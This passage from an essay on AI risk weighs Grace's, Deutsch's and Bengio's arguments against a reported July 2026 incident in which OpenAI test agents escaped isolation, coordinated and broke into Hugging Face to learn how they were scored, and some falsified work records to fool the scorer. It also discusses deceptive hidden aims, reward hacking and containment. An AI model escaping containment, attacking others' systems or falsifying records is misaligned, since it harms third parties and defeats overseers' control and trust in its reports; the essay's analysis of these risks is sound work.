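After years of imaginary examples, this argument now has a real one. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, who work at the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

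In September OpenAI published six more cases of agents misbehaving, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

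Other companies' agents have misbehaved too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's own reports on its models account for 21 of the incidents. A company that publishes more will have more incidents in the collection, so this count doesn't show that Anthropic's agents behave worst.

Measures of task performance gave good warning of what the agents in the July attack could do, without anyone having to decide whether the agents created explanations. The attack used at least three previously unknown security flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone. Several benchmarks had already shown leading models finding unknown flaws and combining them. In tests by the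 UK AI Security Institute, two models consistently took over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which would have taken human experts several working days. The benchmarks were less informative about whether agents would attack a real company without being asked.

Finding an unknown flaw does take some originality, because it requires guessing how a program will behave in circumstances its programmers never considered. Claude made a similar guess when it supposed that a clock had produced the cryptographic seeds. Deutsch's supporters could call such a guess a small explanation or a search through familiar kinds of mistake, but Hugging Face would have had the same problem under either description.

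The agents also had a theory about something they couldn't observe, which was that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They worked hard to get round this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so the theory was false, but it helped lead hundreds of agents into another company's systems. People who worry only about machines that create good explanations should probably also worry about machines that create bad ones.

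### Would a system have the wrong aims?

Grace doubts that a trained system's aims would be very far from what its makers wanted. An older argument held that human values are fragile, because leaving out one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a network trained on photographs hardly ever leaves it out. She expects a system that learns values from many examples to make similarly small errors, which may be harmless, since people's values already differ without causing a catastrophe.

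This is a good reply to anyone who imagines programmers listing human values. It is less reassuring about agents that learn from rewards, because training may reward behavior that nobody wanted. OpenAI found evidence of this when it investigated the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards after doing so. The training may therefore have taught them behavior that OpenAI did not intend.

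Grace allows for a worse possibility, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended aims until it is free to pursue its real ones, which could be almost anything. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence against this, since such a system would behave well there too.

The events of 2026 don't show that any system had aims of that kind. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on very hard or even impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. On this reading, the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, passing the test, in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. But this doesn't explain why some agents, as Wijk and colleagues found, put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to get information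 for the group.

Grace also questions whether future systems will pursue aims single-mindedly enough to be dangerous. She describes a range of thermostats, from one that only switches the heating on and off, to a cleverer one that also opens the windows, to a machine that builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Only a thermostat close to the mining-empire end would try to control everything, and customers may not want to buy it. Similarly, employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. Grace suggests that a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules could tidy up reliably and would have no tendency to become more single-minded.

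She may be right about what customers want, but OpenAI's customers didn't ask for the July attack either. The agents were nowhere near the far end of the range, but they could still look for new ways to reach a goal, divide the work among hundreds of participants and carry on for days. Those abilities were enough to cause a serious incident.

### How much power would it seek?

More resources would help with almost any goal, but getting them takes time and effort. Grace would like some good romance and accepts that controlling the universe might help, but that would be extremely hard, so she spends her time on other things. Similarly, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing has no reason to start raising money for chess research. If most systems have goals that they can reach within days or weeks, few will have a reason to plan to take over the world.

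This is a strong objection to moving directly from "resources are useful" to "the system will seize everything". The premise about resources still holds for smaller seizures, which take less to carry out. The July agents had little time and no plan to rule anyone, but breaking into Hugging Face offered information they wanted. Some of them also researched ways to alter the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents falsified them to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

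As systems become more capable, it will become easier for them to seize more. Whether taking control from humanity could become easy enough to be worthwhile is an unanswered question about quantities, as Grace says of several steps in the argument.

### Could people stop it?

Grace disputes the common argument that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. She thinks it misunderstands where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to what millions of other people have discovered and built, and to how easily they cooperate.

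A machine somewhat cleverer than one person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. The cleverest people also don't run the world today. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

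These comparisons are most convincing when applied to a single machine. Companies can run many copies of a model, and Grace herself thinks that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at working together. The July agents organised large joint projects within days. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if recent trends lasted another ten years, the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow ten billion times. Companies could then run ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people. The trends may well end sooner, but far fewer copies could rival the Manhattan Project's workforce.

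Machines would still have some serious disadvantages. They don't own property or vote, their owners keep what they earn, and people have good reason not to trust them. People can also use AI tools, so AI agents would be competing with humans who have the best available tools. Grace expects agents to have the greatest advantage where events move quickly, and a smaller one in large projects such as advanced science, where a person loses little by stopping to consult a tool.

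Her most general objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or call the police, and that nobody can copy a corporation overnight. She answers that the argument about AI should then state those differences. That seems right, and it would improve the argument. A company that replaced most of its staff with agents would lose some of the protection that its employees now provide.

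The 2026 record on stopping agents is not encouraging. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents improve. The July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended then. But no one has reported that the agents gained lasting control of anything important, and people learned a lot from the attack.

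Each of the four premises is therefore plausible, but none is certain in the strong form that a catastrophe would require. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 per cent. Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could consider it overwhelmingly likely. The incidents since then have made it harder to doubt that agents can pursue unintended plans, but they provide much less evidence about whether such plans could succeed on a large scale.

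### Narrow but dangerous, broad but confined

A higher score for general performance doesn't always mean more danger. Suppose a company trains a model only on biology. The model can design a virus that spreads easily and evades existing vaccines, but it can't write a letter or add up a bill. It would score very low on Legg and Hutter's formula and earn few of the hundred points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. It could still be one of the most dangerous programs in the world if someone who wanted to start an epidemic obtained it.

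This danger doesn't depend on the four premises. The model doesn't need its own aims or the ability to carry out long plans, because a person can supply both. The narrow theorist poses the same danger if its new theories in immunology are useful to an attacker.

Suppose a hospital runs the broad performer on a computer with no network connection, where it can only answer one doctor's questions. Its general score is high, but it can't send money, operate equipment or copy itself. It could still do harm by giving the doctor bad advice or persuading her to connect it to something. Connecting the same model to the hospital's bank account and medical records would make it far more dangerous without changing its score.

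Access also affects whether an ability does more harm or good. When Epoch AI wrote about the July attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting their models' strongest hacking abilities to approved users. Epoch AI thought the models had probably helped security up to then, because people were using them to find and repair flaws. The same abilities could have the opposite effect if anyone could use them. Epoch AI cited estimates that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), was about as good at hacking as restricted-weight models released four to seven months earlier. The restrictions may therefore not work for long.

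Google DeepMind proposed a general scale for AGI, but the company assesses danger one ability at a time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This makes sense because each requires different knowledge and precautions, and an average could hide a serious danger in one area.

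General scores are still useful as an early warning. A long plan to gain power would require many abilities, such as programming, persuasion and managing money, so breadth matters more for a system acting by itself than for a tool that a criminal uses. A model that has improved at almost everything may also have acquired a dangerous ability that nobody has tested yet. Systems can also gain access without anyone's permission, as supposedly isolated agents did when they reached Hugging Face. An examiner would do best to test particular abilities again when a general score rises, and to judge the danger from those abilities, how independently the system acts and what it can reach.

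### When AI speeds up AI research

Skill at AI research is especially important because it can improve all the other skills. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better systems, which then help even more. This could accelerate progress and leave people less time to notice problems.

Researchers have disagreed for some time about how important the use of AI in AI research is. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers believed that companies were on the way to fully automating AI research, which could make AI much harder to understand and control. Others regarded the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Grace points out that feedback loops are common and often slow. People have used technology to improve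 technology for centuries, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs evidence that this loop is fast.

Google DeepMind looked for such evidence in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but that humans remained involved. Yet on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

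These statements conflict less than they seem to. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next systems, which can happen without making the whole process much faster. Google's AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half spent waiting for training runs and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days. The problems may also have been getting harder, offsetting AI's help, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Things may also have changed between the October report and the November interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic than the measurements justified.

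Google's result doesn't rule out an acceleration elsewhere, such as the one METR found at Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring different things.

Most past AI progress doesn't fit very well with an objection Deutsch's supporters might raise, that the loop will stall because better AI requires new ideas. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. The broad performer could make such improvements by trying thousands of known techniques in new combinations, measuring the results and keeping whatever helped. TasteVal showed that models can already choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

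Making small improvements faster would make a considerable difference. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips become about 1.5 times as good for their price, spending on them grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply to growth of about 11 times a year. If AI doubled the speed of work on algorithms alone, each year would bring two years' worth of improvement, making algorithms nine times as efficient instead of three, and total growth would rise to about 34 times a year. Growth would be faster still if the resulting systems sped up the work again. If one doubling took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years.

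Growth like that can't last long, because chips, electricity and the time experiments take would all slow it down. Genewein and colleagues expect it to level off eventually, but they don't know when, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. Small improvements could also run out, and further progress would then need an idea as original as the transformer. If the broad performer were doing the research, it would be stuck until somebody else had that idea. By then, though, competent engineering might already have produced systems that could carry out long plans despite people's efforts to stop them.

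## The risk that follows from the creation of explanations

Deutsch also thinks that advanced AI could be dangerous, but for different reasons. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch traces every threat to civilisation from growing knowledge to weapons in the hands of its enemies. A machine that could create explanations would be a person, and it might become one of those enemies, as any person might. His case, which he makes in an essay, a book and several interviews, comes down to four premises:

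1. A system that creates no explanations is a tool, and it harms people only when someone misuses it or it malfunctions.
2. A system that creates explanations is a person. It has the same rights as other people, and coercing it invites revolt.
3. An AGI could never think anything that humans are inherently unable to think, and technology can remove any difference in speed or memory.
4. Better explanations lead to better morals.

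If all four are true, tools need ordinary engineering precautions, and AGIs need a good upbringing, rights and courts. Special controls on an AGI's thinking would help create the danger they were supposed to prevent.

### Tools and their users

Deutsch calls all computer programs so far TOMs, an old acronym for Totally Obedient Moron. Such a program has no idea what it is doing or why. If a bank's software pays the wrong person, either someone told it to or someone made a mistake in writing it.

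Deutsch also answers Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into paper clips because it has no other goal. He argues that restricting creativity to a single goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a mind that cared only about paper clips would get stuck long before it had converted the planet.

The obvious objection is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company without being told to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents in such incidents as working together towards goals that nobody had specified. But the agents broke into Hugging Face only to learn how a test was scored.

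Deutsch's supporters can call this a malfunction, since OpenAI's mistakes in training and containing the agents helped to cause it. But unlike a car with faulty brakes, hundreds of these agents made plans together, altered records of their work and looked for ways around obstacles. The premise can still be used to classify systems, but calling a system a tool is much less reassuring if tools can behave like this. The claim about narrow creativity is also weaker than it was in 2019, because the agents overcame unforeseen difficulties, though these were tiny compared with the difficulties of taking over the world.

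### Rights and rebellion

Deutsch compares creating an AGI to raising a child. He argues that building an AGI that cannot help playing chess would be the same wrong as leaving a child unable to choose a path in life. Such an AGI would be entitled to rebel, and he expects that sooner or later some would. In a summary of Deutsch's talk, Siskin writes more bluntly that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. As a remedy, Deutsch proposes giving AGIs full human rights and membership of the same culture as everyone else.

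The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that robots could not make credible promises, because a machine with a backup copy has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch answers that the original would have to share its hardware with any running copy, and that courts could fine an AGI. He compares using a copy to escape punishment to a gang boss sending a subordinate to take the blame, which the law already has ways of dealing with. He adds that most people don't keep their promises mainly out of fear.

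A reader raised the charge of slavery in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022). Häggström replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also condemn parents who raise their children to share their values. The reader answered that it is wrong to deny freedom of thought to either children or AGIs. Häggström then asked how an AGI that gets its goals from its developers would be less free than a well-raised child, whose goals come from genes, upbringing and education.

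Parents who teach a child to be honest, however, usually can't stop the child from questioning honesty later, whereas a developer might find a way to make a value permanent. Häggström's comparison justifies giving an AGI good values to start with, but not preventing it from ever revising them, which is what Deutsch mainly objects to.

The practical warning is less certain than the moral one. Enslaved people did rebel, but slavery lasted for thousands of years. Coercion doesn't always destroy creativity either. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber, the Tu-2, while a prisoner. If AGIs responded as he did, their owners could profit from a serious wrong for a long time without facing a revolt.

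It is also unclear whether someone has rights because they can create explanations. Many people think animals deserve protection because they can suffer, whether or not they can explain anything. Thomas's definition of an AGI doesn't mention feelings, but Deutsch told Patel that an AGI could in principle fall in love and be good or evil. Full rights would protect something that nobody can hurt if he is wrong about that, but ignoring him if he is right could mean mistreating an enormous number of people.

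Equal rights would be hard to apply to people who can copy themselves. If one AGI acquired enough computers to run 60 million copies of itself, the copies would outnumber the voters in a country that has 50 million. Deutsch is right that this would be expensive, but if every copy had a vote, the copies would win every election they agreed on. Lawmakers could allow one vote for each original, but then the copies would not have full human rights.

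Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that agreements tend to last when each side needs the other or can hurt it. Two countries with nuclear weapons have a reason to keep the peace because each could destroy the other. If one of them found a way to win safely, the peace would depend on its goodwill. Bengio and colleagues think advanced AI is better compared to an invasive species than to a predator. A predator needs its prey, but companies are designing AI systems to do what humans now do, so those systems may not need humans.

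Deutsch would say that this underestimates goodwill, and he is probably right about most people in a decent society. But decent societies also have police, and no citizen is strong enough to defeat all the others. A settlement based on rights would be much safer if AGIs were not far more powerful than humans, so the second premise relies on the third.

### A year's thinking in nine hours

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which Häggström and his reader both quote, Deutsch concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". He argues from the universality of computation that an AGI could differ from people only in speed and memory. People have been using technology to speed up their own thinking since they invented writing, and he expects this to culminate in add-ons for the brain.

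A large difference in speed would matter a great deal before then. A mind 1,000 times as fast as a human one would do a year's worth of human thinking in under nine hours and forty years' worth in about two weeks. If brain add-ons arrived twenty years after the first such mind, it would already have had the equivalent of 20,000 human years to think. Patel doubted that people could expand their brains so easily, and nobody yet sells an implant that makes people reason even twice as fast.

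Suppose two players enter the same chess program in a tournament, one running it on a 1990s home computer and the other in a modern data centre. The home computer could eventually calculate any move that the data centre can. But the games are timed, so the home computer will lose nearly all of them.

Häggström similarly argues that if being a universal explainer guaranteed people's survival against an army of robots, it would also guarantee that he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. His reader reasonably objected that Deutsch never claimed this. Deutsch's argument is about what minds can understand, so it doesn't settle who would win a conflict. The Incas could have understood steel and gunpowder as well as the Spanish did, but that ability didn't help them in 1532, when Francisco Pizarro captured their emperor with fewer than 200 men.

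The reader also quoted the writer Elliot Temple, who holds that an AGI with 1,000 times a brain's computing power would be roughly as good as 1,000 people. This is true of work that people can divide, such as checking 1,000 separate contracts, but not of a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. A thousand people would need nearly as long as one person to work through such an argument, perhaps a year, while the AGI would need nine hours. Even where the comparison holds, a company that ran a million such AGIs would have the equivalent of a billion people.

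People might try to keep up with fast AGIs by using AI, but Deutsch's other premises make this difficult. If the AI creates explanations, it is a person, and nobody may simply give it orders. If it doesn't, it can take over only what he calls the "perspiration" phases of thinking. Until brain add-ons exist, humans could match fast AGIs only with the help of other AGIs that chose to cooperate. That might work, since people already depend on doctors and lawyers who know more than they do, but humans would not be the AGIs' equals.

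Deutsch's claim about understanding is more convincing. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need more than sixteen years to read the original written version of the Riemann proof. If it were shortened as much as the code later was, reading it would take about a month. People may well be able to understand anything an AGI discovers once someone has simplified it, but still learn about each discovery too late to affect what the AGI does with it.

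### What Archimedes lacked

A fast mind may still have to wait for evidence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, asks why Archimedes, who worked out the law of the lever and came close to inventing calculus, did not discover relativity. The reason is probably that he lacked the necessary tools and evidence, rather than that he was less intelligent than Einstein. He had no algebraic notation and no detailed records of the planets, and the experiments on the speed of light that helped lead to relativity were more than 2,000 years away.

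Luuk imagines the path to relativity as a scale on which prehistoric knowledge is at 0 and the theory is at 1,000. He puts Archimedes at about 150, Leibniz at 600 and Einstein at 950. Einstein had only the last 50 points to cover, and nobody could have covered the distance from 150 in a lifetime.

In the example, Archimedes lacks two kinds of knowledge, one that thought alone can produce and one that requires measurement. Inventing algebra or calculus doesn't require experiments, so if he had thought 1,000 times as fast, fitting 75,000 years of thinking into his 75 years, he might have invented both. But he could not have worked out the result of a particular measurement of light, however long he thought. An AI system today also starts much further along the scale than Archimedes did, with a library that people have not fully exploited.

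Faster thinking, like faster coding in AI research, shortens only part of the work. If a project takes a human ten months of thought and two months of experiments, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast still needs two months for the experiments, so it finishes about six times as fast. If the experiments take ten months and the thinking two, it saves only about a sixth of the time.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which an agent looks for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

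β + (1 − β) × r

When one hypothesis in ten is useful, a superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91 per cent of the time and an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19 per cent of the time, so the superintelligent agent is nearly five times as fast. Its advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine, the ratio of the two β values. The time per test matters more. Even an agent that always chooses perfectly needs 902 units of time when tests are slow, as in a laboratory, but 9.4 when they are 100 times as fast, as on a computer.

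These results give little reason for reassurance. The limit of nine comes from the β values Luuk chose, and assuming a weaker ordinary agent would raise it to 1,000. The simulation also supplies the hypotheses, so it measures how well an agent chooses among them, not whether it can create one. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out knowledge that comes from reasoning alone.

He argues, though, that reasoning alone is rarely enough in the physical sciences. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. That is a good argument about knowledge, but someone who wants to cause harm may not need as much certainty. American physicists had never tested a complete bomb of the type that destroyed Hiroshima. They relied on theory and on careful measurements of how its uranium behaved.

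Luuk accepts that the argument is weakest for computer systems, where a test may take a fraction of a second. An agent trying to break into a network can find out almost immediately whether its guess about a flaw was right. Missing evidence would therefore slow an AGI trying to invent a new weapon much more than one trying to steal money.

### Do better explanations bring better morals?

Some of Deutsch's supporters doubt Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a brilliant mind can have terrible goals. They argue that people improve their moral ideas by criticising them, just as they do their scientific ones, and that a mind able to master physics would almost certainly see why murder is wrong. They add that it would also realise that killing people destroys a source of ideas it could have used.

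Some history supports this view. Villagers who believed witches ruined harvests had a reason to burn people as witches, and a better explanation of bad harvests removed that reason. Deutsch lists other practices that people once considered honourable and now find shocking, including slavery and beating children bloody for disobedience.

Yet many clever people have been cruel. In January 1942, fifteen senior Nazi officials, eight of them with doctorates, met at Wannsee, outside Berlin, to organise the murder of Europe's Jews. Deutsch could reply that their theories about race were false, and that people with better theories would not have held the meeting. This reply doesn't work for a poisoner, who needs an accurate explanation of how the poison acts but learns nothing from that explanation about whether to use the poison.

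Deutsch's supporters would do better to say that moral knowledge is a subject of its own, which improves when people work on it. But then progress in physics doesn't bring moral progress with it, and a mind might never take up the subject. If it is content with its goals, it has little reason to look for mistakes in them. Häggström comments that he has adopted the goals his genes and upbringing gave him and is perfectly happy with them, and he thinks AGIs will most likely feel the same about theirs.

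Deutsch's account of prehistory also casts doubt on the premise. He thinks prehistoric people were fully able to create explanations, but he calls them "monstrously inhuman in the actual content of their thoughts". If he is right, the ability existed alongside terrible morals for hundreds of thousands of years. He expects AGIs in an open society to do better, but he has no doubt that some will be criminals. If one in a thousand became a criminal, a population of a million AGIs would include a thousand criminals.

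A mind 1,000 times as fast as a human's could fit 300 years of moral thought into less than four months, but it would still have to wait for slower people to notice what it was doing to them and object, and it could do a lot of harm in the meantime. Their objections matter because much of the moral criticism of the past 300 years came from people who had suffered under the old ideas, such as former slaves who wrote about their lives.

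### Predicting discoveries

All these arguments involve predictions about minds that nobody has built. Popper thought that predictions of this kind face a logical limit. Suppose someone in 1900 had predicted that in 1915 a physicist would explain gravity as the curvature of space and time. Making that prediction would have required the central idea of the theory, so the discovery would have happened in 1900. Nobody can predict the content of a future discovery without making it now. Since discoveries change what people do, Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the long-term course of history either.

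Some of Deutsch's supporters have used this argument against *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. They call such forecasts prophecy, however much mathematics goes into them. When their critics point to "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting world events, the supporters answer that none has ever predicted the content of a new scientific discovery.

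Both sides can be right, because their claims concern different kinds of prediction. A life insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, METR can measure a trend in what AI systems do without knowing which ideas will continue it. A forecast that time horizons will keep growing at their recent rate may be wrong, but it isn't logically impossible, because it doesn't include the content of any discovery.

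Popper's argument does give a reason to distrust trends over long periods, since they may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. METR's estimate from January 2026 implied that horizons would roughly triple by November. At the rate METR reported in November, they would have grown about sevenfold over the same ten months. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because METR had also introduced new tasks. Still, anyone who relied on the earlier trend would have underestimated progress.

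The same uncertainty applies to reassuring predictions. Siskin's summary includes Deutsch's view that there is no sign of AGI being imminent. But if AGI depends on a single philosophical breakthrough, as Deutsch believes, that breakthrough could come without any sign, next month or in two hundred years. His prediction that brain add-ons will let humans keep up also depends on a future invention. Supporters who reject *AI 2027* as prophecy have themselves predicted that AI will remain a tool and won't cause long-term unemployment, which also depends on what people discover.

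Deutsch's belief that every interesting problem is soluble offers little reassurance, because a solution can come too late. Antibiotics can cure plague, but people discovered them about six centuries after the Black Death. If nobody can know what people will discover, nobody can be sure that the discoveries needed for safety will come before the dangerous ones.

### A scientist with no aims

Bengio's conclusion about systems that explain is almost the opposite of Deutsch's. He wants to build a machine that explains the world as well as possible and has no aims of its own. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI. LawZero, the non-profit he co-leads, is developing it.

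Their 2025 proposal divides agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have strong wishes but can hardly affect anything. Scientist AI would have great intelligence, no goals and very few affordances, because it could only estimate the probability that a statement is true.

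The system would consider many theories at once and weight each by how well it fits the data and how short it is, with every extra bit of length halving the weight. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the trial results equally well, but the second takes two more bits to state. The first gets 80 per cent of the weight and the second 20 per cent. If the first gives a 0.1 per cent chance of serious liver damage and the second gives 50 per cent, the system reports about 10 per cent. A system that considered only the best theory would report 0.1 per cent and might let a dangerous drug through.

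Deutsch objects that this kind of calculation, called Bayesian updating, can only adjust or choose among existing guesses, not produce new ones. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns guessing to a separate component, the generator. The generator may propose anything, including misleading or self-serving arguments, because a neutral estimator then assigns each statement a probability of being true. This is quite close to Popper's conjecture and criticism, although a strict follower of Popper would refuse to give theories probabilities.

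Two features are meant to keep the estimator neutral. The first, contextualisation, rewrites each claim in the training data as a statement that someone made it. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model might start repeating them. Scientist AI would instead be trained on statements such as "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", which are true. It would learn more about people who believe in a flat Earth without treating their belief as true.

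The second is consequence invariance, which means training never rewards the estimator for the effects of its answers. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If training rewarded correct forecasts after the event, it could teach a system to make its own predictions come true. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask during training how likely the failure would be if the system gave each of several possible answers. They say ensuring accurate replies to such questions is an open problem.

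Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on the remaining danger. They consider harms that would require many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly declaring the steps of a plot safe. Their theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors up to 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem is useful only if C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments rather than measurements.

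LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It could be easy to build such an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

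### Can a system explain without wanting anything?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system without aims would be a poor scientist. Observation alone often can't show what causes what, as with the protein and the inflamed joints, so a scientist has to intervene. A commenter replied that the system could learn a lot from how people already talk about causes. The author answered that such a system would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

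Fornasiere and colleagues partly accept the description. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system averages the theories' predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. But a person could ask it which experiment would be most informative, and Bengio and colleagues think its probabilities would be enough to design one. The person would have to want to know which theory is right, but the system would supply the theories and work out how to test them.

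Deutsch would expect this arrangement to fail, because he holds that objectives are ideas like any others, which thinkers create and improve as they search. In 1964 the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of a faint hiss in their antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. A system whose only objective was a quiet antenna might have found a way to filter out the hiss and missed the discovery.

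So creating explanations probably does sometimes require changing the question. But Penzias and Wilson could change their question without wanting more power or caring who ran the country. Deutsch moves too quickly from choosing problems to being a person with a whole life to direct. Bengio and colleagues may be making the opposite mistake. They put whatever agency creative thought requires into separate code that people can inspect, but their safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way. If good explanations need a lot of this agency, much of the danger may shift to that code, which they haven't shown to be safe.

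Even a simple wish to know more can cause trouble, as the July attack showed. A system that badly wanted to settle a question in physics might have similar reasons to take someone else's computers or laboratory equipment. This supports LawZero's decision to leave curiosity out, even if the system is a less capable scientist without it.

The cases from 2026 don't settle the matter. Claude explained where the cryptographic seeds came from even though people had chosen the problem for it, so a system can create at least some explanations without choosing its own problems. But developers train models like Claude partly by rewarding them for success, so Claude's work doesn't show what a system without any goals could do.

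People may also want to keep choosing which problems to work on. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It (2026)* argues that understanding doesn't by itself determine what to try to understand next. The paper would leave the goals of research to human institutions and the communities that research affects, partly because a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. This is ordinary democratic control of science if the AI is a tool, but if the AI is a person, Deutsch would say that people have taken away its freedom to choose what to think about.

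An experiment could help decide between Deutsch and Bengio. Researchers could train a Scientist AI and an ordinary agent on the same data, give both the same puzzling observations, and let people run whatever experiments either system suggested. If the Scientist AI, which has no aims, produced new theories as good as the agent's, creating explanations would not require a will. If it kept missing discoveries that the agent made by changing the question, LawZero would have to choose between a safer system and one that was better at science.

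## Which systems each measure would place under safety rules

Lawmakers and companies already have to decide which systems need precautions, so they can't wait for the results of such an experiment. They rely on criteria that are easier to check than intelligence: the range of tasks a model can do, the computing power used to train it, or whether it has a particular dangerous ability. None of the main laws and company policies uses the ability to create explanations as a criterion.

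### Breadth and computing power

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its rules for general-purpose AI to any model that displays "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a task-performance measure with no numerical threshold. The broad performer clearly meets it, and the narrow theorist almost certainly doesn't. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, although a model can do damage during testing, as happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

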